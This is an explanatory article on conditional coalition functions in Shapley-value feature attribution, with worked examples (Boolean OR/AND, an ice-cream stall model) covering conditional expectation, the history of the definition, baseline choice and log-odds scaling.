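# Conditional coalition functions: valuing subsets of features when explaining one prediction

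## Why does explaining one prediction require a value for every subset of features?

In machine learning, a conditional coalition function is a rule that gives a number to every subset of the inputs behind one prediction. The number is the model's expected output given only the inputs in that subset, minus the model's average output. The Shapley value, one of the most popular ways of dividing a prediction among its inputs, is calculated from such numbers. It comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how groups form and share what they earn, and the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953.

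A trained model is a function f, fitted to past cases, that takes the features of a new case and returns a prediction, such as a price or a probability. The feature vector x lists the values of the n features for one case, such as a person's age, sex and income, and f(x) is the prediction for that case. Some models are simple enough to understand by reading them, but others, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, combine the features in so many steps that even experts struggle to see why the model made a particular prediction.

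Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, begin with a Titanic passenger whose predicted chance of survival is 67%, compared with about 32% for passengers overall. Being a woman accounts for all of the increase. Travelling third class and being an adult both lower her chance, though her age does so only slightly. The model is naive Bayes, a simple classifier whose formula, on a logarithmic scale, is a sum with one term per feature, so each feature's contribution can be read directly from it. Most models can't be separated this way, and they wanted a method that would work on any classifier.

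What such a method should deliver is a sum. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write the prediction as a base value plus one number for each feature:

f(x) = φ_0 + φ_1 + φ_2 + … + φ_n

The explanation always compares the prediction f(x) with the average prediction, which is the base value φ_0. The other numbers, one for each feature, add up to the difference. *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) gives the example of a model that predicts the probability that a certain driver will crash. There, the features' numbers add up to the difference between that driver's probability and the mean over everyone with a licence.

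### Why one feature at a time is not enough

A simple way to estimate a feature's contribution is to hide that feature and measure how much the prediction changes. Two general methods from 2008 did this, one by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko and the other by Lemaire and colleagues. Štrumbelj and Kononenko used a small example to show that this approach can fail.

In Boolean logic, "1 OR 1" gives 1. Hiding the first input doesn't change the result, because a single 1 is enough, and the same is true of hiding only the second. If we measure each input's contribution by how much the result changes when we hide that input alone, both contribute nothing, even though the result depends only on these two inputs.

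Removing features one at a time can understate the importance of features that carry overlapping information, which are common in real data. A lender's model might use both an applicant's yearly salary and the average monthly deposit in the applicant's bank account. If only one is hidden, the other still provides much the same information, so both may look unimportant even if income decides the case. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), a survey of 26 explanation methods, likewise notes that removing features individually can give correlated features scores near zero even when they matter a great deal as a group.

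One could instead start with both inputs unknown and reveal one. Štrumbelj and Kononenko treat all input values as equally likely. Three of the four possible pairs give 1, so the expected result is 3/4 when neither input is known. Learning that the first input is 1 raises this to 1, a rise of 1/4, and learning only the second input does the same. The two contributions add up to 1/2, but the total rise from 3/4 to 1 is only 1/4. Revealing one input at a time therefore counts the redundant information twice, whereas hiding one at a time misses it.

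With "1 AND 1" the errors are reversed. The starting value is 1/4, knowing one input raises it to 1/2, and knowing both raises it to 1, a total rise of 3/4. Hiding one input at a time gives each input 1/2, and the sum of 1 is too high. Revealing one at a time gives each 1/4, and the sum of 1/2 is too low. Neither recipe consistently overestimates or underestimates, so no simple correction will fix them. What an input adds depends on what is already known, and each recipe measures it in only one state of knowledge.

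The solution is to consider every subset. In "1 OR 1" the two inputs can be learned in two orders. In each order, the first input learned accounts for the whole rise of 1/4 and the second adds nothing. Averaging over both orders gives each input 1/8, so together they account for the full rise.

If a model adds up its features, each multiplied by a fixed weight, and the features are independent, then a feature adds the same amount whatever other features are known. Aas and colleagues prove this for linear regression, where one comparison per feature would therefore be enough. In other cases the number of subsets becomes a burden, because n features have 2^n subsets. Ten features have 1,024, and the 28 features in the mortgage-default model that Aas and colleagues explain have more than 268 million.

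### Cooperative games and the Shapley value

Game theorists averaged over orders of arrival long before anyone applied the method to models. A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a function v that gives every subset of them a number. A subset S is called a coalition, v(S) is its worth, and the empty coalition is worth zero. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes v(S) as the amount that S can be sure of winning whatever the other players do. The problem is how to divide v(N), the worth of all the players together, among them.

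Shapley's answer is to let the players arrive in random order, with all orders equally likely, and to pay each player the average of what that player adds on arrival. Call the amount that player i adds to a coalition S, which is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the incremental contribution of i to S. The Shapley value of i is then

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction looks forbidding but only counts orders. There are n! orders altogether. Player i arrives straight after exactly the members of S when those members come first, in any of |S|! orders, and the remaining n − |S| − 1 players come last, in any order of their own. The fraction is the share of all orders in which this happens, so for any one player the weights sum to 1. With three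 players, a player's contribution to the empty coalition has weight 1/3, the contributions to each of the two possible single partners have weight 1/6, and the contribution to the other two together has weight 1/3.

In one of Shapley's own examples, each player owns either a right glove or a left glove. A pair sells for a dollar, and odd gloves are worthless. Suppose there are two right gloves and one left. The owner of a right glove adds a dollar only when joining the left glove's owner alone, which has weight 1/6, so each of these two owners gets about 17 cents. The owner of the left glove adds a dollar to every coalition except the empty one and gets the remaining 67 cents. In a competitive market, the price of a right glove would fall to zero because there is one too many. Hiding one player at a time also gives each right glove a value of zero, because the other right glove still completes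 the pair. The Shapley value also gives more to the owner of the scarce glove, but it gives the replaceable players something, much as it does with the two inputs of "1 OR 1".

Four properties single out this division from all others. They are properties of games, and nothing in them refers to a model.

- **Efficiency.** The players' shares add up to v(N).
- **Symmetry.** If two players add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them, they get the same share.
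- **Dummy.** A player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- **Linearity.** If one adds two games together, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of that player's shares in the two. Multiplying a game by a constant multiplies the shares by it.

Only one division can satisfy all four. In the simplest kind of game, a group W earns an amount c once all its members are present, and nobody earns anything otherwise. Players outside W are dummies and get nothing. Players inside W are interchangeable and their shares must add up to c, so each gets c divided by the size of W. Every game is a sum of simple games like this, one for each group of players, with negative amounts allowed. Linearity therefore fixes the shares in all of them.

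Štrumbelj and Kononenko derived their method from interactions. They define a group's interaction as the part of its worth that its smaller subgroups do not account for, and split it equally among the features in the group. For "1 OR 1" the interactions are 1/4 for the first input alone, 1/4 for the second alone, and −1/4 for the pair, because the two inputs together are worth less than the sum of their separate worths. Each input gets 1/4 plus half of −1/4, which is again 1/8. They prove that this rule always produces the Shapley value.

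To apply cooperative game theory to a prediction, we treat the features as players and the prediction's distance from the average as the amount to share. Much of cooperative game theory is about which divisions keep players from leaving, but features cannot refuse to take part, as Covert and colleagues point out. The four properties therefore have to be justified as sensible accounting rules rather than as fairness to the players. Efficiency is easy to justify this way, because an explanation is harder to read when its values don't add up to the prediction. The dummy property is harder to justify, because whether a feature that the model ignores is a dummy depends on how one defines v, and researchers disagree about that.

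### Conditional expectation and dependence

Defining v for a model means deciding what output to expect when only some of the features are known. The standard statistical notion for this is the conditional expectation, which is the average of a quantity over only the cases where the known facts hold. Suppose a commuter's bus takes 40 minutes on each of 30 rainy days and 30 minutes on each of 70 dry days. Without knowing anything about a given day, the commuter should expect the overall average of 33 minutes. If the commuter knows it is raining, the conditional expectation is 40 minutes.

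Now suppose the commuter has not checked the weather but sees a neighbour leave the house with an umbrella. The neighbour takes it on 27 of the rainy days and 3 of the dry ones, and the average bus time over those 30 days is 39 minutes. The umbrella doesn't affect the bus, but seeing it changes the expected time because umbrellas and rain go together. Statisticians call two such quantities dependent, meaning that learning one changes the probabilities for the other. If the neighbour decided by tossing a coin, umbrella and weather would be independent, and seeing the umbrella would leave the estimate at 33 minutes.

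Features are very rarely independent in observational studies and machine learning, according to Aas and colleagues. For example, older people tend to have had their driving licences for longer, and larger houses tend to have more bathrooms. If you know some of the features, you can usually infer something about the rest.

### The numbers that the model does not supply

The Shapley formula requires a value for each of the 2^n coalitions. For the coalition of all features, we get this value by running f on x. Nearly all the other coalitions can't be valued this way, because most models accept only a complete feature vector. For example, a formula that multiplies age by income has no output for an applicant whose age is unknown.

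One remedy is to train a separate model on each subset of features, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko did in earlier work with the same aim. The numbers then describe a crowd of other models, though, and the one whose prediction needs explaining is only one of them. The alternative is to keep the model and fill the gaps with something. Some methods in Covert and colleagues' survey put in zeros, others a default value chosen by the user, and others again average the output over many possible values. The choice matters a good deal, as three ways of filling in an unknown input of "1 OR 1" show:

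| Unknown input | Neither known | First known | Second known | Both known | Share of each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 0 and 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/8 |
| Set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every row uses the same model, instance and Shapley formula. Subtracting the figure for "neither known" makes each row a proper cooperative game whose shares satisfy all four properties, so the axioms do not determine which row to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution (2026)*, a taxonomy of such methods, describes this choice as often the most consequential one in Shapley-based explanation. Lundberg and Lee define the value of a subset as the conditional expectation of the model's output, given the feature values that are known.

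## How is the conditional coalition value built from the model's output?

In symbols, Lundberg and Lee's value for a coalition S is the conditional expectation

m(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

X is the feature vector of a randomly chosen case, X_S is the part of X in the coalition, and x_S holds the values of those features in the case we want to explain. The vertical bar means "given that". The conditional coalition value is v(S) = m(S) − E[f(X)]. Subtracting E[f(X)] gives the coalition with no known features a value of zero. Many papers, including Aas and colleagues and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), skip the subtraction and write v for m(S) itself, so the same symbol can mean two different numbers.

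When every feature has finitely many possible values, m(S) is a weighted sum. Write U for the features outside S, and u for one combination of values that they might take:

m(S) = Σ_u f(x_S, u) × P(X_U = u | X_S = x_S)

The conditional coalition value is the model's average output when the coalition's features are fixed at their values in x and the other features vary as they do among cases with those values. The calculation runs the model on every possible completion of the feature vector and weights each output by the probability of that completion among those cases. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates this with a small dataset, averaging only over the rows that match the explained case on the one known feature.

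Only the second step needs information beyond the model, because it depends on the population. Two banks could use the same model on different kinds of customers. They would make the same prediction for a given applicant but could get different coalition values.

### A worked example

An ice-cream stall might use a model to predict hourly sales from two yes-or-no features, whether it is sunny (feature 1) and whether it is warm (feature 2).

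| Sunny | Warm | Probability | Predicted sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 40 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The two features are dependent, since 80% of sunny hours are warm, compared with 20% of other hours. We want to explain the prediction of 40 for an hour that is both sunny and warm, x = (1,1).

If we know neither feature, all four rows are possible and the expected output is the average prediction:

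E[f(X)] = 0.4 × 40 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 19

Now suppose we know only that it is sunny. The two rows without sun drop out. The remaining rows have probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, which add up to 0.5, and dividing each by 0.5 gives the conditional probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. So

m({1}) = 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 20 = 36

If we know only that it is warm, the first and third rows remain, again with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2:

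m({2}) = 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34

With both features known, there is nothing left to average, and m(N) is the prediction itself.

| Known features | m(S) | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 0 |
| Sunny | 36 | 17 |
| Warm | 34 | 15 |
| Both | 40 | 21 |

With two features, the Shapley value averages over two orders. Sunshine adds 17 if we learn it first and 21 − 15 = 6 if we learn it second, so its share is 11.5. Warmth adds 15 if we learn it first and 4 if we learn it second, so its share is 9.5. The two shares add up to the 21 extra sales.

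Part of the 17 arises because sunny hours tend to be warm. If they were warm only half the time, as hours in general are, m({1}) would be 30 instead of 36.

The value of a coalition depends only on the known features. For an hour that is sunny but cold, m({1}) is also 36, even though the model predicts only 20 sales for that hour. Covert and colleagues formally require any method for removing features from a model to give the same value to two cases that agree on the known features. Some methods don't meet this requirement. For example, blurring part of a photograph leaves large shapes such as mountains visible, so the output still depends on the pixels that were meant to be hidden.

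### Why the mean and not the median

Aas and colleagues mention the conditional median, the middle output among cases that share the known values, as another way to summarise the outputs that remain possible. They prefer the mean because it reflects the whole distribution, is the most common estimator in prediction, and minimises squared error. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) gives the same reasons.

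The ice-cream stall example illustrates the point about squared error. Suppose we know only that it is sunny and must guess the model's prediction. If we guess 36, the mean, we are off by 4 in 80% of cases and by 16 in the rest, so the average squared error is 64. If we guess 40, the median, we are exactly right in 80% of cases and off by 20 in the rest, so the average squared error is 80. The median does better on absolute error, with an average of 4 compared with 6.4 for the mean.

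The choice changes the explanation a good deal. The median is 40 whether we know sunshine, warmth or both. With neither known, half the probability lies on outputs of 10 or less and half on outputs of 20 or more, so any number from 10 to 20 is a median. If we take the midpoint, 15, every coalition except the empty one is worth 25, and each feature gets 12.5. With the median, the explanation therefore doesn't show that sunshine is more informative about sales than warmth. Using the median also treats an hour that is probably warm as if it were certainly warm.

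The mean has another advantage for models that add up the outputs of many smaller ones. The conditional mean of a sum is the sum of the conditional means, so the coalition values of the smaller models add up to those of the whole. Medians don't always add up. For example, if one model outputs 0, 0 and 3 for three equally likely cases and another outputs 0, 3 and 0, both medians are 0, but the summed outputs are 0, 3 and 3, with a median of 3.

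A median can still make sense when a few extreme outputs would pull the mean a long way, as often happens with predicted survival times after a diagnosis. *Explainable AI for survival analysis* (2024) proposes a variant called median-SHAP for these predictions. Its reference point is the median prediction, which belongs to an actual patient, while the mean may not match anyone's prediction. A doctor can therefore explain a prognosis by comparing two people. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024), a review, considers median-SHAP severely limited because it works only for models that predict survival times directly, which few people use.

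### When the known value has probability zero

Many features, such as temperature or income, vary continuously. The probability that a temperature is exactly 21.37 degrees is zero. The usual rule for conditional probability divides the probability that both events happen by the probability of the known event, which here would mean dividing zero by zero.

The solution is to work with densities, which measure probability per unit of length, such as per degree. If p is the joint density of the features, then the conditional density of the unknown features is

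p(u | x_S) = p(x_S, u) / p(x_S)

wherever the density p(x_S) of the known values is above zero. The sum for m(S) becomes an integral:

m(S) = ∫ f(x_S, u) p(u | x_S) du

If some of the unknown features are discrete and others continuous, we sum over the former and integrate over the latter.

For example, suppose people in a survey have lived in their city for between 0 and 10 years, with all lengths equally likely. Each has lived in their current flat for some part of that time, again with all lengths equally likely. A model adds the two numbers. For someone who has been in the city for 6 years, the time in the flat has a density of 1/6 between 0 and 6, and averages 3 years. So m({1}) = 6 + 3 = 9.

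Nobody in the survey has lived in the city for exactly 6 years, so we average the model's output over people in a narrow range and then shrink the range. The average is 9.75 for people who have lived there for 6 to 7 years, 9.075 for 6 to 6.1 years, and 9.0075 for 6 to 6.01 years. Conditioning on an exact value means taking the limit of these averages, which here is 9.

How we narrow the range can matter, though. Suppose two independent numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, turn out to be equal. If we let their difference shrink to zero, the first number averages 1/2. If we let their ratio approach 1 instead, it averages 2/3, because a 1% gap is wider between large numbers than between small ones. This is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. Conditioning on an event with probability zero is ambiguous until we say which quantity we are conditioning on. Coalition values avoid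 this ambiguity because they always condition on the features themselves, and changing a feature's units or replacing income with its logarithm makes no difference.

Probability theory formally defines the conditional expectation without limits, as a rule that assigns a number to every possible value of x_S. The rule's average over any range of those values must equal the model's average output for the cases in that range. At the stall, the rule gives 36 for sunny hours and 2 for the others, and since half the hours are sunny, the average over all hours is 19. With a continuous feature, we could change the rule at a single point without affecting any of these averages, so the definition doesn't determine m(S) for a single case. In practice, people use the version that varies smoothly with x_S, if one exists, and the density formula gives this version for well-behaved models and distributions.

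If a feature is income to the nearest cent, probably no other row in a real dataset has the same value as the explained case, so there is nothing to average and m(S) has to be estimated another way. A decision tree sorts cases into groups, called leaves, and each leaf covers a range of values for each feature. For models built from decision trees, *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (2021) replaces the condition "income is exactly this amount" with "income is in this leaf's range". The new condition has a positive probability, so there are usually matching rows, but they include people whose income is only roughly the same.

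### How the definition developed

The conditional definition was published several years before anyone tried to find a general way to calculate it for dependent features. In 2009, Štrumbelj, Kononenko and a colleague used a method that trains a separate model for each coalition. Štrumbelj and Kononenko later explained that this spared them from going through every combination of values for the missing features. Lipovetsky and Conklin had used the same approach in 2001 to measure the importance of features in linear models.

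Retraining on a subset of features gives the same value as conditioning when the models are exact. Suppose the stall's model gives the true average sales for each kind of weather, and a second model, trained with sunshine as its only feature, gives the true average for sunny hours. The second model must then output 36, the same as the conditional value, because the average over all sunny hours is the average of the warm-sunny and cold-sunny averages, weighted by how common each kind of hour is. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, accordingly treat retraining on every subset as a brute-force way of computing what they call expectation Shapley values. In practice, the two approaches give different numbers because each model has its own errors.

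In their 2010 paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko switched to a single model and the equal weights of the "1 OR 1" example to avoid assumptions about which feature values matter more. At the stall, this gives each kind of weather a weight of 1/4, so the average prediction is 17.5 instead of 19, and m({1}) is 30. These numbers would stay the same even if sunny, cold hours never occurred.

The conditional form then appears in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2013; in print 2014). One equation defines the expected prediction when only some feature values are known, which is m(S) here. The next subtracts the expected prediction when no values are known, which gives v(S). To compute these quantities, however, the paper assumes that the features are independent, so it can draw a case at random and replace the values of its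 coalition features with those of the explained case. If the random case is (2, 4, 6), the explained case is (3, 5, 7), and the coalition contains the first and third features, the model runs on (3, 4, 7). The coalition's value is the average change in output that the replacement causes.

In the stall example, the method would take random hours and set the weather to sunny. Half of those hours would be warm, so the method would give m({1}) = 30, while the paper's definition gives 36.

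*Explanation and Reliability of Individual Predictions* (Kononenko, Štrumbelj and colleagues, 2013) uses the same definition and assumption for models in general, but describes an exception, the probabilistic radial basis function network. This classifier contains its own estimate of how the features are distributed, built from bell-shaped clusters. It classifies a case with missing features by dropping those features from the description of each cluster. This amounts to conditioning on the known values under the network's own distribution, so it can account for dependence between features. For other models, the calculation still differed from the definition. *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* (Robnik-Šikonja, 2018) still presents the expected conditional prediction as the key component of the Ljubljana group's methods, but one of them, EXPLAIN, replaces a hidden feature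 with each of its possible values, weighted by how common each value is overall.

Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper has a similar gap. It defines SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) values by the conditional expectation, then lists two optional assumptions that make this expectation easier to compute. If the features are independent, one can draw the unknown ones without regard to the known ones. If the model is also linear, one can use the mean of each unknown feature instead of averaging over draws. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, point out that the method proposed in 2017 therefore estimates a different quantity from the one defined. The estimated quantity, minus the average prediction, is the marginal coalition value, which fixes the features in S and draws the others as if they were independent of those in S.

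*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls the conditional version "Conditional Expectations Shapley" and credits its specific form to Lundberg and Lee. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2013 equations suggest that they deserve at least as much credit for the definition, although Jullum and colleagues note that the approach became widely known only after 2017.

In 2019, Aas and colleagues kept the conditional definition but dropped the assumption that features are independent. They instead estimated the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones. As far as they knew, no one had studied how dependence between features affects Shapley explanations of single predictions. The work on radial basis function networks is a partial exception, but it applied only to those networks, while their method works with any model.

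Researchers still disagree about which version is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional form as standard in the field, while *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the marginal form as dominant in recent work. The available software supports the second view. Jullum and colleagues reviewed the main packages, including the most popular one, Lundberg and Lee's shap library, and found that almost all of them compute only marginal values. "SHAP values" reported today were therefore most likely computed with the marginal shortcut from 2017 rather than that year's conditional definition.

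## Why is the average prediction subtracted, and what are the empty and full coalitions worth?

At the ice-cream stall, subtracting the average prediction turns the empty coalition's value from 19 into 0 and the full coalition's from 40 into 21. In general, with ∅ for the empty coalition,

v(∅) = E[f(X)] − E[f(X)] = 0

v(N) = f(x) − E[f(X)]

The 21 is the amount that the explanation has to divide among the features.

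Game theorists require the empty coalition to be worth zero, and *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) includes this in its definition of a cooperative game. Without it, Shapley's properties can contradict each other. Suppose every coalition, including the empty one, is worth 19. No player adds anything to any coalition, so the dummy property gives each player nothing, but efficiency requires the shares to add up to 19. The stall's 19 average sales are like this. The model predicts them before we learn anything about the hour, so we can't credit them to either feature.

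### The constant cancels

The subtraction doesn't change the Shapley values. If we subtract any constant c from the value of every coalition, the incremental contribution of feature i to a coalition S is

[m(S ∪ {i}) − c] − [m(S) − c] = m(S ∪ {i}) − m(S)

The constant c cancels in every such difference. A Shapley value is a weighted average of these differences, so it doesn't depend on c. Sunshine adds 36 − 19 = 17 if we learn it first and 40 − 34 = 6 if we learn it second, the same amounts as after the subtraction.

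The same differences show why the shares add up to 21 rather than 40. If we learn the features one at a time, in any order, each step starts at the value where the previous one ended. The intermediate values cancel, so the steps add up to m(N) − m(∅).

The constant does matter to rules that use the coalition values themselves instead of differences between them. Gevaert and Saeys mention one such rule, which scores a player by the average worth of the coalitions that include that player. Sunshine's score is 38, the average of 36 and 40, before the subtraction and 19 after it. Another defect of the rule is that the scores need not add up to what the players earn together. In Gevaert and Saeys's example with three players, the scores are 4.25, 5 and 6, but the players earn only 8 together.

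### Two ways to write the same explanation

Since the constant cancels, subtracting it is optional. Aas and colleagues leave it in and report the average prediction separately as φ_0, which they call the "non-distributed gain", a fixed payoff that doesn't come from the actions of any player. In the stall example, the explanation is then 40 = 19 + 11.5 + 9.5. Štrumbelj and Kononenko subtract the average first and divide the remaining 21 among the features. A paper's value for the empty coalition shows which convention it uses.

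The advantage of keeping m(S) is that every number is an expected output in the model's own units, such as 36 ice creams for a sunny hour. Subtracting the average prediction shows how far each coalition moves the expectation, and the standard theorems about cooperative games then apply without changes.

For a linear model with independent features, Aas and colleagues give the correct general formula for φ_0, which is the intercept plus each weight times the mean of its feature. Lundberg and Lee instead state that φ_0 is the intercept b alone, the model's output when all features are zero. Each feature's share is its weight times its value minus its mean, so b and the shares add up to the prediction only if the weighted feature means sum to zero.

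In an example from Štrumbelj and Kononenko, the intercept and the average prediction could be confused because they are equal. The model is 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4, and both features range evenly from −1 to 1, so their means are zero and the average prediction is 4. If the features ranged from 0 to 2 instead, both means would be 1 and the average prediction would be 3. For x₁ = 1/2 and x₂ = 1/3, the prediction is 4 and the shares would be −1 and 2. Adding the shares to the average prediction gives the correct 4, while adding them to the intercept gives 5.

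The name of the average can also mislead. Some papers call E[f(X)] the marginal expectation, but *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses that term for the marginal coalition value without the subtraction. That quantity has a value for every coalition, whereas E[f(X)] is a single number. At the stall, it is 30 for sunshine and 25 for warmth. It always equals E[f(X)] for the empty coalition, where no features are fixed, and may equal it for other coalitions by chance.

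Janzing and colleagues argue for the marginal definition over the conditional one, but both give 19 for the empty coalition and 40 for the full one. The two definitions therefore divide the same total among the features and differ only in the values they give the coalitions in between.

### Which average should it be?

The definition uses the mean of the model's predictions. Many people instead use the mean response, the average of the actual outcomes, such as the sales the stall recorded. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* describes the average response in the training data as a common estimate of φ_0.

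The shapr package has no default for the average prediction, which it calls phi0, so the user must supply it. Jullum and colleagues, who develop the package, recommend the mean response if the model is approximately unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to about zero. The package's manual on CRAN, the main archive for R packages, also suggests the mean response but calls the mean of the training predictions a reasonable alternative. The introductory example from Norsk Regnesentral, the Norwegian institute behind the package, sets phi0 to the mean response for a boosted decision tree model.

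For a linear regression with an intercept, fitted by least squares, the two means are exactly equal on the training data. For other models they can differ:

- A model fitted to minimise absolute error aims at the median outcome. If a few houses are very expensive, its average prediction will usually be lower than the average price.
- Developers of a fraud detector may train it on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest payments, even though only 1% of real payments are fraudulent. Its average prediction on real payments will then usually be well above 1%.
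- If the model's output is on a different scale from the response, such as the logarithm of a price, the mean response is the wrong number even for a perfect model.

The mean prediction seems a better default than the mean response. The definition requires it, computing it takes only one run of the model over the training data, and the other coalition values are also averages of predictions. When the two means differ, using the mean response attributes the model's overall bias to the features.

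### Compared with whom?

The average also depends on which cases are included. Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, the documentation of a commercial explanation tool, points out that a model's output scale has no natural origin, so we can only explain how far a prediction lies from a chosen point. That point can be the average output over a set of cases or the output for a single case. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) uses a single case to explain why a forecast changed between two runs, so its empty coalition is the first run and its full coalition is the second.

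Aas and colleagues describe a similar difference between Shapley values and LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to similar cases. In their crash-risk example, LIME compares the driver with similar drivers instead of with everyone who has a licence.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats the choice of reference as an answer to the question "Compared to what?" It cites an experiment by Sturmfels and colleagues with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the explained case. For the same model and case, changing the baseline from all zeros to the feature means could reverse the signs of most features' scores. The survey argues that this dependence on the baseline is a fault only if researchers fail to report their baseline or if they present the result as the only correct one. This seems right, since scores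 computed from different baselines answer different questions.

At the stall, we might ask why sales in this hour should be higher than in sunny hours generally. The reference group is then sunny hours, 80% of which are warm, and the average prediction is 36. Learning that it is sunny doesn't change the expected output, because every hour in the group is sunny. Learning that it is warm raises the expected output to 40, so sunshine gets 0 and warmth gets 4.

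To get this answer, we must recalculate every coalition value for the new group. If we only replace 19 with 36 and keep the old values of 36, 34 and 40 for the other coalitions, sunshine gets 3 and warmth gets 1. These also add up to 4, but they aren't the answer to either question.

Practical shortcuts can also change the baseline. Large reference datasets slow the calculation, so Seldon's tool warns users when theirs has more than 300 rows. It can replace the rows with fewer cluster centres, each weighted by the size of its cluster, but the model's output at a centre isn't always the average output of the cluster. For example, if a model squares its only feature and a cluster contains the values 0 and 2, the average output is 2, but the output at the centre is 1. The tool also lets users weight individual rows, for instance when some groups are over-represented.

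### Probability or log-odds

Many classifiers calculate log-odds and convert them to a probability at the end. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so a probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0 and a probability of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.20.

Suppose the reference group is two people with predicted probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. The mean probability is 0.7, which has log-odds of 0.85. If we average the log-odds instead, we get 1.10, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75. The results differ because the conversion from probability to log-odds is nonlinear.

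The shap library can produce either number. According to its documentation, the kernel explainer's log-odds option computes expectations in probabilities and gives the explanation in log-odds, so the baseline would be 0.85. The tree explainer's "raw" setting, also according to the documentation, explains the log-odds of a yes-or-no XGBoost classifier directly, so the average is 1.10. Seldon's documentation describes converting before calculating the expected value. Read literally, this also gives 1.10, although Seldon's tool is built on shap.

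The choice can change the sign of the total. A third person has a predicted probability of 0.72, or log-odds of 0.94. This prediction is slightly above the average probability of 0.7 and above the log-odds baseline of 0.85, but below the log-odds baseline of 1.10. The features together therefore raise the prediction relative to the first two baselines and lower it relative to the third. Converting the finished Shapley values won't fix this, because the value of every coalition between the empty and full ones is also an average, taken either before or after the conversion.

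Using the mean response as phi0 is especially risky here. If responses are recorded as 0 or 1 and 70% of them are 1, their mean is 0.7. Using 0.7 as phi0 when explaining log-odds makes the baseline too low by 0.4 in the example, even if the model's probabilities are right on average.

Log-odds also fail at the extremes, because a probability of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds. A GitHub bug report for Seldon's tool, *KernelShap returns no explanations when link='logit'*, describes how one such prediction in a batch causes an error that leaves the user with no explanations, even for the other cases. The report suggests patching the conversion. If a patch capped probabilities at 0.999999, the prediction's log-odds would be 13.8, and with three more nines they would be 20.7. The total to be divided would then depend mostly on the cap.

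### What a wrong baseline does to the shares

Subtracting the wrong constant from every coalition does not change the Shapley values, as shown above, but an error in the empty coalition's value alone does. This error can occur in shapr, where the user supplies phi0 and the package estimates the other values from the data.

Suppose the number used for m(∅) is too high by an amount e. The empty coalition enters feature i's Shapley value only once, in the difference m({i}) − m(∅). The weight of that difference is

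0! (n − 1)! / n! = 1/n

which is the share of orders in which feature i comes first. The difference is too small by e, so every feature's share is too small by e/n.

If we use 20 rather than 19 at the stall, sunshine adds 16 instead of 17 when we learn it first, and still adds 6 when we learn it second. Its share falls from 11.5 to 11, and warmth's share falls from 9.5 to 9 in the same way.

The full coalition's value, m(N), enters each feature's Shapley value only when that feature comes last, which also happens in 1/n of all orders. If m(N) is too high by e, every Shapley value is too high by e/n.

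| Value used for the empty coalition | Value used for the full coalition | Sunshine | Warmth | Baseline plus shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 40 | 11.5 | 9.5 | 40 |
| 20 | 40 | 11 | 9 | 40 |
| 19 | 41 | 12 | 10 | 41 |
| 20 | 41 | 11.5 | 9.5 | 41 |

The shares in the second row are wrong, but with the baseline they still add up to the correct prediction of 40, so checking the sum won't reveal the error. It would reveal a wrong value for the full coalition.

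*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) splits each Shapley value into two parts. The first is the same for every feature and equals the total, m(N) − m(∅), divided by n. The second differs between features and sums to zero across them. At the stall, the first part is 21/2 = 10.5, and the second is +1 for sunshine and −1 for warmth. The empty and full coalitions affect only the first part. The coalitions in between determine the second, so an error in the value of one of them moves credit between features but doesn't change the total.

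A wrong baseline therefore preserves the order of the features and the gaps between them, but a feature with no effect on any coalition gets −e/n instead of zero, and a small positive share can become negative. Many charts rank features by the absolute value of their shares, and that ranking can change too. For example, shares of 3 and −2.5 would become 2.5 and −3 if each fell by 0.5.

An error of 1 is plausible. The stall's predictions have a standard deviation of about 18, so if we estimated their average from a random sample of 300 hours, the typical error would be 18 divided by the square root of 300, or about 1. With many features, each share would change only slightly, but the errors would still add up to 1.

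### The full coalition is the prediction itself

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* treats the empty and full coalitions as special cases, the full one because its value is f(x). The methods it compares estimate values only for the other coalitions.

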